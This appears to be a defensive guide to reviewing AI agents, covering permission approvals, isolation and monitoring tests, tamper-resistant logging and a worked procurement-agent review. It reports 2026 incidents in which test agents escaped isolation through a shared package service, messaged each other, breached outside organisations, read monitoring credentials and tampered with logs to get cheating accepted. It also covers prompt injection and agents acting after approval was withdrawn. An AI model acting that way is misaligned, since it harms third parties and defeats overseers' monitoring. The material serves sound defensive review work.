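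The case for the agencies' rule is that an agent that misunderstands an action will probably also misjudge whether to ask about it. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, a tester can check it with one call, and a named person is responsible for it. A separate classifier avoids some of the agent's errors but makes its own, particularly when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently stress-tested auto mode. According to Yan's summary of its benchmark, automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

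The case for using a model to review commands is that nobody can list every dangerous one in advance, and the same command may be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. Asking a person about every command that isn't on a list brings back consent fatigue. The classifier also did better than people in Anthropic's test.

However, those people were clicking through many routine prompts. High-impact actions should be much rarer, and a person who sees one well-described request a week may do far better. These studies did not test that situation. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and auto mode alone would not satisfy ASD's September control on human approval.

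A reasonable design uses both human approval and a classifier. The operator names the high-impact actions and requires a person's approval for each. The classifier reviews the remaining actions and may block them, but it can't override the operator's rules. Ask rules in Claude Code match a command as written, so the same action written another way might not trigger the prompt. The tester should try each high-impact action in at least two forms. If any form runs without approval, the company needs to remove the credential that made it possible.

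## Agents that left their test environments, 2026: isolation and monitoring coverage

Approval steps and narrow credentials protect a company only on the routes an agent is supposed to use. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems from environments the companies believed were isolated. A review therefore has to test whether an agent can reach anything outside its approved list, and how soon somebody would notice if it did.

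### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so it depended on isolation to prevent harm.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the isolation the company had intended. Each agent ran in its own container, a closed-off environment on a shared machine, without direct internet access. Agents got software from a package service inside OpenAI's network instead of a public site.

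The containers had no direct internet connection, but the agents could reach the package service, which could reach the internet. Many agents also shared one credential for the service. They used the service to leave each other messages and eventually to leave the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while trying to complete the test.

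OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct many of these steps to the minute. It had also received several warnings.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the message board was |
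| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the package service failed, which led to evidence of an administrator-level compromise | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new runs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
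| 20 July | Evidence that linked the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, and disclosed the incident publicly the next day |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

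The alerts in June and early July worked, and somebody investigated them. The failure came afterwards, when staff assessed how serious the activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

Outside evidence covers only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

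OpenAI has since restricted outbound traffic to approved destinations and put two separate layers of network controls around high-risk agents. It has also extended its monitoring of chain of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious event, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June.

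OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate knowing what the agents had done, so the estimate is weak evidence about how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar incident.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

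Parnes (2026), an executive at a security vendor, writes in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. If so, the machines lacked the isolation Anthropic expected, and a tester could have found this out by trying to open a web page from one of them.

OpenAI's environment might well have passed that test, because its containers had no direct connection. A reviewer therefore needs to check the services around the agent as well as the agent's own connection.

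### How long discovery took

OpenAI's agents also accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government in September. Parnes puts the delay before Australia was notified at 84 days.

| Case | Event | Operator's discovery | Time to discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 11 July, first confirmed release of production data | 20 July | 9 days |
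| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | No later than 30 July | Up to four months |
| Medicare portal | June | August | One to three months |

The Hugging Face figure depends on where the count starts. Agents first used the package service to reach the internet on 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face. A company measuring its own discovery time should start from the first forbidden action, because that is its first chance to prevent harm.

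The three cases suggest that planning to discover an incident within hours is too optimistic, although they can't establish a typical delay and any such comparison leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered. Notification also needs its own deadline. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it found the link, but the Australian government did not hear until the month after OpenAI knew.

### Coverage by tool and by action

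Monitoring coverage is the share of an agent's actions recorded by a system that the agent cannot alter:

coverage = actions in the protected record ÷ all actions the agent took

Suppose an agent has ten tools, and a gateway logs every call to eight of them. The supplier reports 80% coverage, measured by tool. If 600 of the agent's 1,000 actions in a normal week go through the two unlogged tools, a document search and a command line, the log covers only 40% of its actions.

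Suppose also that 20 of the week's actions are high-impact, such as payments and deletions. Five of these go through logged tools and 15 through the command line. The company notices the low figure and starts logging the document search, which accounts for 550 actions.

| Measure | Before | After logging the search tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage by tool | 80% | 90% |
| Coverage by action | 40% | 95% |
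| Coverage of high-impact actions | 25% | 25% |

The overall figure is now excellent, but the log still misses three out of four high-impact actions. These are usually a small share of what an agent does, so they barely affect the average. They need a separate figure, with a target of 100%. The gateway can enforce this by writing a log entry before each high-impact call and refusing the call if the write fails, but these actions then stop whenever the log is unavailable.

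The total number of actions is hard to establish because the company's own log doesn't show which actions are missing from it. The reviewer should compare the log with an independent source. For example, if the mail server sent 130 messages with the agent's credential and the agent's log contains 118, 12 messages are unaccounted for. Either the logging sometimes fails or the agent can bypass the gateway.

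A single log entry can also represent many actions. If the agent runs a script that deletes 500 files, the command line's log may record only one command. For tools like the command line, the affected system should keep its own record of what changed.

Monitoring coverage can be high without anybody watching. OpenAI's records were detailed enough to reconstruct the intrusion thoroughly, but its staff did not recognise it until it was over.

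### Tracing an action to an agent, a grant and a person

When an investigator finds a suspicious email, the record should identify the agent that sent it, the permission grant the agent used and the person it was working for. The table shows a sufficient record for one email from the reporting assistant.

| Part of the record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Agent and run | `report-assistant`, run 3127 |
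| Person | The analyst who asked for the report, by employee number |
| Permission grant | Grant 118, version 2 |
| Credential | The token's identifier, never the token itself |
| Action and arguments | `send_email`, the recipient, and a fingerprint of the attachment |
| Decision | Allowed, with the rule that applied and the name of any approver |
| Result | The mail server's number for the message |
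| Time | 09:05:12 UTC, from a clock that the agent cannot set |

The record needs the version of the grant because grants change. Without it, an investigator in December may be unable to tell whether the grant in force in September allowed this recipient. If one agent started another, the record also needs the number of the parent run, so that an investigator can trace the action back to a person. The run number would have been especially useful at OpenAI, where many agents shared one credential for the package service.

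The log should include refused actions. Suppose the assistant tries 30 times to open the payroll folder and the policy decision point refuses each time. A log of only completed actions would omit these attempts, which are a strong sign that something is wrong.

There is no settled official list of log fields. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is still examining how its log management guidance should change for AI systems. A reviewer can test the record by tracing an entry back to the analyst, and also by picking a permission grant and listing everything the agent did under it.

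### Keeping the agent out of its own log

An agent that can change its log can remove the evidence of a mistake or an attack. Letting it only add entries is also dangerous, since it could write false ones or hide a real one among thousands.

In a summary of the METR and Redwood investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs as part of trying to get the test's scorer to accept cheating. OpenAI also found such attempts, but says none that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a company blog post, says that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. If so, a transcript from the agent's own environment is poor evidence unless a separate record confirms it.

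The gateway or the receiving service should therefore write the log and store it on a machine that the agent's credentials can't reach. The agent's explanations can be worth keeping, but only as claims. At Replit, the agent's output included a false claim that recovery was impossible.

The company can make changes to the log detectable by chaining its entries, so that each new entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one. If somebody alters entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 51. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate the later fingerprints, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a system with different administrators.

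The reviewer also has to check whether the agent can obtain credentials for the monitoring system. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Denying an agent access to the log file is not enough if it can obtain a key that lets it change what reaches the log.

### Testing isolation before launch

As in the earlier tests of permissions, the tester uses the agent's credentials without the model, this time from inside the agent's environment.

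1. Try to contact a test server that the company has set up on the internet. Check the test server's own log as well, because an error message inside the environment doesn't prove that nothing got out.
2. List every service the agent can reach. For each one, find out whether the service can contact the internet or another internal network, and whether a request from the agent can make it do so.
3. Leave a harmless marker in each shared service during one run, and try to read it during another. If this works, agents that are supposed to be separate can exchange messages.
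4. Give the tester administrator rights on the agent's machine and repeat the first step. This shows whether a second barrier holds after the first has failed.
5. Confirm that production systems reject the agent's test credentials.

The first step addresses the mistake in Anthropic's evaluations. The second and third would have drawn attention to OpenAI's package service, though they might not have revealed the unknown software flaws that the agents later found. The fourth is useful when flaws are unknown because it does not require the tester to know how an attacker would get in.

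A single test before launch goes out of date. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. The tests should run automatically after every configuration change. The software can also repeat the first test before each run and block the agent from starting if the test server answers.

### Testing alerts with a planted event

The alerts need a separate test, in which someone causes an event that monitoring should catch. A simple method is to leave a decoy credential, which security staff call a canary, where the agent could find it. The credential gives access to nothing and no legitimate task needs it, so any attempt to use it should raise an alert.

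Suppose the reviewer puts a decoy key in the folder next to the approved records. At 22:00 on a Thursday, a tester uses it under the reporting assistant's identity. The company decided before the test that an alert must reach the on-call engineer within five minutes and that the engineer must stop the assistant within 30 minutes. The tester records when the alert arrives, whether the log entry identifies the run, and when a normally permitted call first fails because the assistant has stopped.

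The test should count as failed if the alert arrives but the assistant keeps running. OpenAI's monitoring on 27 June would have passed a test that checked only for the alert. The on-call engineer shouldn't know when the test will happen, and should have the authority to stop the agent without first finding a manager. The company also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. OpenAI is working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation in that case.

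One planted event tests one alert. If the tester plants 20 varied events and monitoring catches all of them, the true miss rate for similar events could still be about 14%. A decoy also can't detect an agent that misuses its ordinary permissions, such as by sending the right report to the wrong approved recipient. Some planted events should therefore use only tools the agent is allowed to call.

The test should also include harmless activity. If the monitoring produces 200 false alarms a day, staff will soon dismiss alerts without reading them, as tired users approve permission prompts.

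### The October 2026 practices of NIST, NSA and CISA

The ten voluntary practices that the three US agencies published on 16 October deal with this kind of incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the document's title as "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but deployers can use it too.

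The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to supervise it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. Under these definitions, OpenAI would have had an event to escalate in May, well before anyone outside the company was harmed.

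Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. This distinction is hard to apply during an incident. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by the security vendor BeyondTrust, which points out that investigators usually don't know why an agent acted, though they do have its identity, permissions and a record of its actions. Alerts should therefore depend on what the agent did, and the same person should be able to stop it whatever the cause.

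For preparation, the agencies recommend the minimum necessary access, single-use infrastructure, and a strict list of network destinations behind a monitored gateway. They tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also recommend drills, a way for outsiders to report problems, and mechanisms for stopping agents quickly. A reporting channel for outsiders could have helped OpenAI, since Hugging Face knew about the intrusion first.

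Operators should define each agent's permitted boundaries and place canaries to detect when it crosses them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that both people and AI systems should try to defeat the monitors. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that monitoring should cover the model, the surrounding software, the host machine and the network. The agencies also suggest using several monitoring models, preferably from different families, so that they are less likely to all miss the same thing. The agent must not be able to touch the monitoring tools or the logs. Lebanon24 also mentions trusted timestamps and a record of refused actions.

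Monitoring these layers together covers gaps left by monitoring each one alone. Participants at a NIST workshop said that conventional network and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection or unauthorized actions by an agent, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Monitoring the model's text can miss actions that the model does not write down beforehand.

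The most useful practice for a reviewer is to have the operator confirm that the monitors, logging, network lists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent after an incident. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July after repairing the flaws it knew about, and by the next day the agents had left their test environments again. The same checks make sense before a first launch.

### The cost of fuller logging

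Lebanon24 reports that BeyondTrust's research found coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 user requests. At two kilobytes per entry, logging those commands would take about 2.6 gigabytes. Keeping the full text that the model read and wrote might take 200 kilobytes per command, or 256 gigabytes in total, which costs more but is still manageable for most companies.

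Staff time is the larger expense. Reading each command for ten seconds would take about 3,600 hours, the work of 22 full-time employees over those four weeks. Random sampling is a poor substitute when serious incidents are rare. An unnamed laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, according to Lebanon24. A random 1% sample of those evaluations would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Software therefore has to examine every entry and pass a small number to people, always including high-impact actions.

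Fuller logs also create a privacy risk. The text an agent reads can include customers' messages, medical details or an employee's questions about a dispute at work. Managers could use a complete copy to watch their staff, and thieves could find all of this information in one place. The thief who stole Drift's tokens searched customer records for passwords, and an agent's log could contain passwords too.

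A sensible compromise is to keep the short record for every action and handle the full text separately. The company can remove passwords and tokens before storing the text, encrypt the rest, and require a stated reason and a second person's approval to open it. The short record may be enough for routine reads, but the full text is usually worth keeping for high-impact actions because an investigator may need to know what the model had read. An investigator can use a fingerprint to prove that two copies of a document match, but can't recover deleted contents from it.

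The retention period should reflect how long it takes to discover an incident. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, its record of an access in June is gone by August, as it would have been in the Medicare case. Keeping the short records for a year would have covered all three cases. Companies can keep full text for less time, perhaps six months for high-impact actions and a few weeks for the rest, with a way to suspend deletion as soon as somebody suspects an incident.

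## A worked review of a procurement agent

In one scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals and communicate with suppliers. The scenario suits a complete review because such an agent can read confidential documents, write to outsiders and move money. The organisation wants the agent to work without interruptions, so it gives it wide access to its finance systems, email and stored contracts. It checks these permissions once, at launch, and never again. Meanwhile, other agents begin to depend on what the procurement agent produces and to trust what it does.

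An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker modifies contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The logs record these actions under the trusted agent's identity, so they look legitimate and take longer to detect.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners don't explain how the attacker gets from the tool to the privileges. The attacker could use a stolen credential or text that the model follows as instructions, so the reviewer has to limit what the agent can do as well as what its tokens give access to.

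### The agent as submitted

Suppose a manufacturer with 300 suppliers wants to launch a procurement agent. The agent has six tools, and an outside company runs the connector behind `read_contracts`. The project team submits the configuration below, and the reviewer adds the tiers, from 1 for reading to 4 for irreversible or security-relevant actions.

| Tool | Identity used | Grant | Tier | Record kept |
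| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `read_contracts` | `procurement-svc`, an account shared with two other agents | Every contract, with no expiry | 1 | The connector company's log |
| `read_email` | The purchasing manager's own login | Her whole mailbox | 1 | None |
| `send_email` | The purchasing manager's own login | Any recipient | 3 | Her "sent" folder, which the agent can edit |
| `create_purchase_order` | `procurement-svc` | Any supplier and any amount | 3 | The order system's log, under the shared account |
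| `approve_payment` | `procurement-svc` | Any invoice | 3 | The finance system's log, under the shared account |
| `change_bank_details` | `procurement-svc` | Any supplier | 4 | The new details only |

None of the grants names a task or the person the agent works for. The reviewer therefore asks for a separate identity for the agent, a complete grant for each tool, and a log that records every call and that the agent cannot alter. The other findings differ by tool.

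| Tool | Finding | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `read_contracts` | A break-in at the connector company exposes every contract. | The agent can open only the contract of the supplier in the current task. |
| `read_email` | The agent can read personal messages and password resets. | The agent reads a separate purchasing mailbox. |
| `send_email` | The agent can send contracts to anyone. | The agent saves drafts, and the mail server refuses to send with its credential. |
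| `create_purchase_order` | An issued order can commit the company to any amount. | The agent creates drafts, and a buyer issues them. |
| `approve_payment` | The agent can approve payment for an order it created. | The team removes the tool, and finance staff approve payments. |
| `change_bank_details` | One false change redirects every later payment to that supplier. | The team removes the tool, and the agent can only file a request. |

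The limit on contracts also protects suppliers from each other. Without it, a supplier could plant text in an email asking the agent to include a competitor's prices in its reply. A buyer checking the draft might not notice where the figures came from.

A change of bank details belongs in the fourth tier even though it takes seconds to reverse. Suppose the company pays a supplier $20,000 a week, and an attacker replaces the account number just before a payment. If the supplier waits 30 days before asking about the missing money, the company will have sent the attacker five payments totaling $100,000. Each payment would be for the correct amount on a genuine invoice, so checking the invoices would not reveal the fraud.

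The last three tools are also dangerous together, because an agent that has all of them can order from a supplier, change where the money goes and approve the payment. Companies usually divide these steps between employees. Dividing them between agents may give less protection, because similar agents can fail together. For that reason, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, advises against using agents to review agents as a primary safeguard.

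The reviewer must also find out which other agents use the procurement agent's output. Suppose an invoice-matching agent treats the message "order 5120 approved" as proof of approval. Anyone who controls the procurement agent can then get an invoice accepted without using the payment tool. The matching agent should look up the order in the order system instead. To test this, the reviewer can send it an approval message for an order that doesn't exist.

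### Three acceptance tests

After the team makes the corrections, the reviewer runs acceptance tests, which the agent must pass before launch. The reviewer should accept records from the services that allowed or refused the calls as evidence. A screenshot of the settings or the agent's own statement that it lacks a permission isn't sufficient.

| Check | Test | Pass | Evidence to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
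| An unregistered agent is refused | Use a valid company certificate that isn't in the agent register to call the contract connector, mail server, order system and finance system | All four refuse the call | Each service's log entry for the refusal, and for a permitted call with a registered certificate |
| A withdrawn permission takes effect at the next request | Queue a draft order, withdraw the grant, release the queue, then make a new call with the unexpired token | Both calls fail | The time of the withdrawal, and both refusals with the grant's number |
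| A change of bank details cannot proceed without approval | Call the function with the agent's credential, file a request that nobody approves, then get approval for one account number and submit another | The supplier's bank details stay the same throughout | The finance system's history of the supplier's record |

The unregistered agent should present a genuine certificate, because a service could reject a forged one without checking the register. The permitted call matters too, because without it the test could not distinguish a working service from one that is offline and refuses everything.

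Withdrawing a permission doesn't change an access token that a server has already issued, because, as Ibrahim and Li point out, the token's contents are fixed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 permission systems for agents and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke permissions after setting them. Reducing a permission can also leave an outdated token in use. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) cites an example from the security organisation OWASP in which a procurement agent gets authorization for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase still goes through on the earlier token. The tester should therefore repeat the test, lowering the limit instead of withdrawing the permission.

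The agent's good behaviour is poor evidence here. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models on tasks in which an approval or another necessary condition changed while they worked. Their instructions stated the authorization rule. Without notice of the change, all five usually completed the task anyway, even when they could have found it by checking. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by three of the models and fewer by the other two.

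Checking approval at the moment of the action worked much better. In a separate set of coding tasks, three models tried to publish 12 changes to production after approval was withdrawn. A service that checked only the state of the code published all 12, while one that also checked the approval published none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agent then published to a test environment, which it had separate permission to do, so a refusal doesn't have to end the task.

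The bank details test includes a mismatched account number because an approval may not cover what the agent does. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for three agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover the action the agent took. In the other five, an approval remained usable after the facts behind it had changed, such as when somebody rewrote an approved script.

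Two checks that are each correct can together allow an unauthorized change. Suppose a finance employee approves a new account number for version 7 of a supplier's record. Somebody then edits the record, which becomes version 8. A second employee approves the change for version 8 but withdraws that approval an hour later. One check looks for any approval that is still active and finds the one for version 7. The other looks for any approval that matches the current record and finds the one for version 8. Both checks pass, although no active approval covers the current record. Santos-Grueiro proposes requiring a single approval that meets every condition when the change takes effect.

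The tester should also look for other ways to redirect a payment. Some finance systems let a user create a second record for an existing supplier, or enter an account number on an individual invoice. If the agent's credential permits either, removing `change_bank_details` has done little to prevent payments from being redirected.

### The decision and its conditions

If the corrected agent passes all three tests, the reviewer recommends approving it for six months, for reading and drafting only. The agent may read its purchasing mailbox and the relevant contract, and may save draft emails and orders. It has no credentials for sending emails, placing orders, making payments or changing supplier records.

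Even this needs a written exception under the joint guidance, which tells organisations to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks. Supply contracts contain prices that the company would not want to disclose. The exception should explain why the agent needs the contracts and why it can open only one supplier's contract at a time.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement already in use for coding agents that help scientists run computing workflows. The agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's own project folders without approval. They always need approval to submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. They also need it to write elsewhere in the home directory, because such a change could alter their own permissions. The operators have not yet let any class of action run fully without confirmation. A scientific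 system has different risks from a finance department, but this one shows that an agent can be useful with these limits.

The reviewer writes down in advance what would justify each further permission.

| Further permission | Evidence required | Limits that remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send email | 300 consecutive drafts in which staff corrected no recipient, price or promise | Only addresses in the supplier register |
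| Issue purchase orders | 300 consecutive draft orders that buyers issued unchanged, and a successful test of cancelling an order | Existing suppliers at contract prices, up to $1,000 an order and $3,000 in 24 hours |
| Approve payments | Three months of recommendations that match finance staff's decisions, including the rejection of 50 planted false invoices | A separate identity, only orders that a person issued, a confirmed delivery, and up to $1,000 a payment and $3,000 in 24 hours |
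| Change bank details | No evidence would be enough | A person makes every change |

These numbers are examples, and even a perfect result would leave some doubt. After 300 drafts without a serious error, the true error rate could still be about 1%. After 50 rejected invoices, the agent could still miss about 6% of similar ones. The limits must therefore keep losses tolerable when the agent is wrong.

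Changes to bank details get no such path because automating them would save little time. If suppliers change their details 20 times a year and each check takes 15 minutes, the company spends five hours a year on the checks. For each change, an employee should call the supplier on the number in the signed contract, since an attacker could have supplied the number in the email.

Shajari also proposes expanding an agent's authority in stages, with some sensible rules. Skill at analysis doesn't justify permission to act, so each permission should have its own evidence, taken from records the agent doesn't control. The company may also need to withdraw permissions faster than it grants them. Shajari has not tested staged expansion, and evidence from a trial may transfer poorly to real use. For example, draft orders can show that the agent chooses the right parts, but not how suppliers will react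 when it starts issuing orders itself.

### Remaining risks and their owners

Under the joint guidance, organisations should define risk ownership in their policies. For the procurement agent, the operations director makes the final decision, and each remaining risk has a named owner who signs for it.

| Remaining risk | Owner |
| --- | --- |
| Planted text produces a misleading draft, and a buyer sends it or issues the order | Purchasing manager |
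| The connector company leaks a contract that the agent was allowed to open | General counsel |
| An employee approves a fraudulent change of bank details that the agent forwarded | Finance director |
| An attack uses only permitted actions, and monitoring detects it late | Operations director |

An owner should have the authority to stop the agent and be responsible for whatever the company would lose. The project team shouldn't be the owner, because a delay would hurt it more than a leaked contract would. The security team can explain a risk, but it shouldn't accept one on behalf of the department that benefits from the agent.

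Later permissions would add further risks. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found two main unresolved gaps, one of which is how to limit the combined effect of many permitted actions. The procurement agent has daily limits for orders and payments, but no limit covers all its actions together. Once it can issue orders, it could place small ones with 30 suppliers over several weeks and fill a warehouse with unneeded parts. The purchasing manager would have to accept this risk before the agent received that permission.

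### When the approval lapses

The approval lapses early if the agent gets a new tool, a new model, wider permissions or a new data source, or if there is an incident. Some of the evidence may still apply, so the review does not always have to start from scratch.

| Event | Evidence that no longer applies | Until the new review is complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tool | The list of what the agent can reach, and the assessment of combined permissions | The tool stays disconnected |
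| New model | Error rates for drafts and recommendations, and trials with planted instructions | The agent returns to reading and drafting |
| Wider grant | Tests of the old limits on that service | The old grant stays in force |
| New data source | Trials with planted instructions, and the assessment of what the agent could disclose | The source stays disconnected |
| Incident | Anything the incident contradicts, and all evidence if the cause is unknown | The agent stops, or only reads if the owner is sure that this is safe |

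If the agent gets a new model, the 300 correct drafts are only weak evidence of how it will perform, because the old model wrote them. Tests that bypass the model, such as the one with the unregistered certificate, don't need to be repeated because their results still hold.

To detect the event, the surrounding software can compute a fingerprint of the model version, instructions, tool list and grants, then compare it with the fingerprint in the approval. If they differ, the policy decision point allows only the permissions in the right-hand column. This check won't detect changes a supplier makes to a hosted model without changing its version name, so the contract should require notice of such changes.

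### Assurance-conditioned authorization

Shajari's proposal would make this process automatic. Assurance here means justified confidence, based on evidence, that an agent will act acceptably. The proposal separates two questions about a piece of evidence. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and current, and applicable if the conditions it depends on still hold. It counts only if both are true:

usable evidence = valid ∧ applicable

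The symbol ∧ means "and". A test report on the old model remains valid after the company switches models, but it no longer applies. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent hasn't changed. If a shortage doubles the price of steel, tests at normal prices may not show how well the procurement agent handles the higher prices.

The system works in four steps:

1. A person sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, which the system can never exceed.
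2. When something changes, the system checks which evidence depended on it and which claims about the agent still have support.
3. The company's policy determines how much authority the remaining claims justify.
4. If the authority changes, the system increases a version number. Any action authorized under an older number must get a new authorization before it can proceed.

Shajari built a prototype for an agent that trades shares and ran it with a simulated broker. In one test, the ceiling was $30,000 an order, and the policy initially allowed $10,000. The test then changed the market from familiar to unfamiliar conditions. The evidence was still valid but no longer applied, so the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent lost its permission to trade live. The agent regained both the original limit and the permission when familiar conditions returned. Under a more tolerant policy, the agent kept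 live trading on the same evidence, with a limit of $5,000. Changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect on the agent's authority, as intended. The system also rejected an order authorized before a reduction in the agent's authority, and the order never reached the broker.

These tests show that the system follows its rules, but not that the rules would prevent harm at a real company. Shajari wrote both the system and the tests, didn't compare it with a competing system, and has pending patent applications in this area. The tests supplied each change directly, so they don't show whether the system would detect changes on its own.

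The proposal assumes that the agent cannot alter the policy or bypass the checks, that the sources of evidence are honest, and that somebody has listed everything the evidence depends on. Shajari acknowledges that an agent might behave better in tests than in real use, which would make even valid and applicable evidence misleading. An attacker could also trigger false warnings to keep reducing an agent's authority and stop its work.

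A reviewer can use the main idea without the software by writing down the conditions each test result in the file depends on, such as the model version, the set of tools or the price range. When one of these changes, anyone can see which results to discard.

### Is a full review of every agent too slow?

The procurement review might take five working days. At that rate, a company with 200 agents would need 1,000 working days, or between four and five full-time reviewers for a year. Employees who wait months for a review may also start using agents without registering them, which could make security worse.

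But most agents don't need such a detailed review. The depth of the review can depend on the highest tier the agent can reach, as in this example with assumed numbers.

| Highest tier | Review | Agents | Days each | Total days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Check the identity, register entry, credentials and data | 120 | 0.25 | 30 |
| 2 | Also test the undo procedure and the withdrawal of permissions | 50 | 1 | 50 |
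| 3 | Also test limits, approvals, alerts and planted instructions | 24 | 3 | 72 |
| 4 | Full review, with a named owner for each remaining risk | 6 | 5 | 30 |

The total is 182 days, which one person could manage in a year. Agents with access to secrets or confidential data need a deeper review than is standard for their tier, even if their access is read-only.

Reviewers classify an agent by the highest tier it can reach, whatever its description says. As submitted, the procurement agent could reach the fourth tier, even if the team had intended it only to draft orders. With the corrections, it can reach only the second. Teams that want a quick review therefore have a reason to request fewer permissions. The reviewer also has to consider what other agents do with the agent's output. If another agent automatically issues every draft order, the procurement agent effectively reaches the third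 tier.

The short review must test whether the agent is in the right tier. The tester uses every credential the agent can find to try a harmless version of an action from a higher tier, such as deleting an empty test record. If the action succeeds, the agent gets the deeper review.

*AI Security Priorities* recommends putting the reviewer's efficiency ahead of the agent's convenience. In practice, the project team could submit its tools, credentials and grants in a standard form, and the review could start only when the form is complete. If all agents use the same gateway, the company can review the gateway once and run the acceptance tests automatically for each new agent.

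Some agents will still be put in the wrong tier, and a short review is the least likely to catch the mistake. Giving a full review to six randomly chosen agents from the lowest tier would take another 30 days a year. If several of them have more access than their forms list, the company should stop relying on the forms and check the credentials of all 120 agents.
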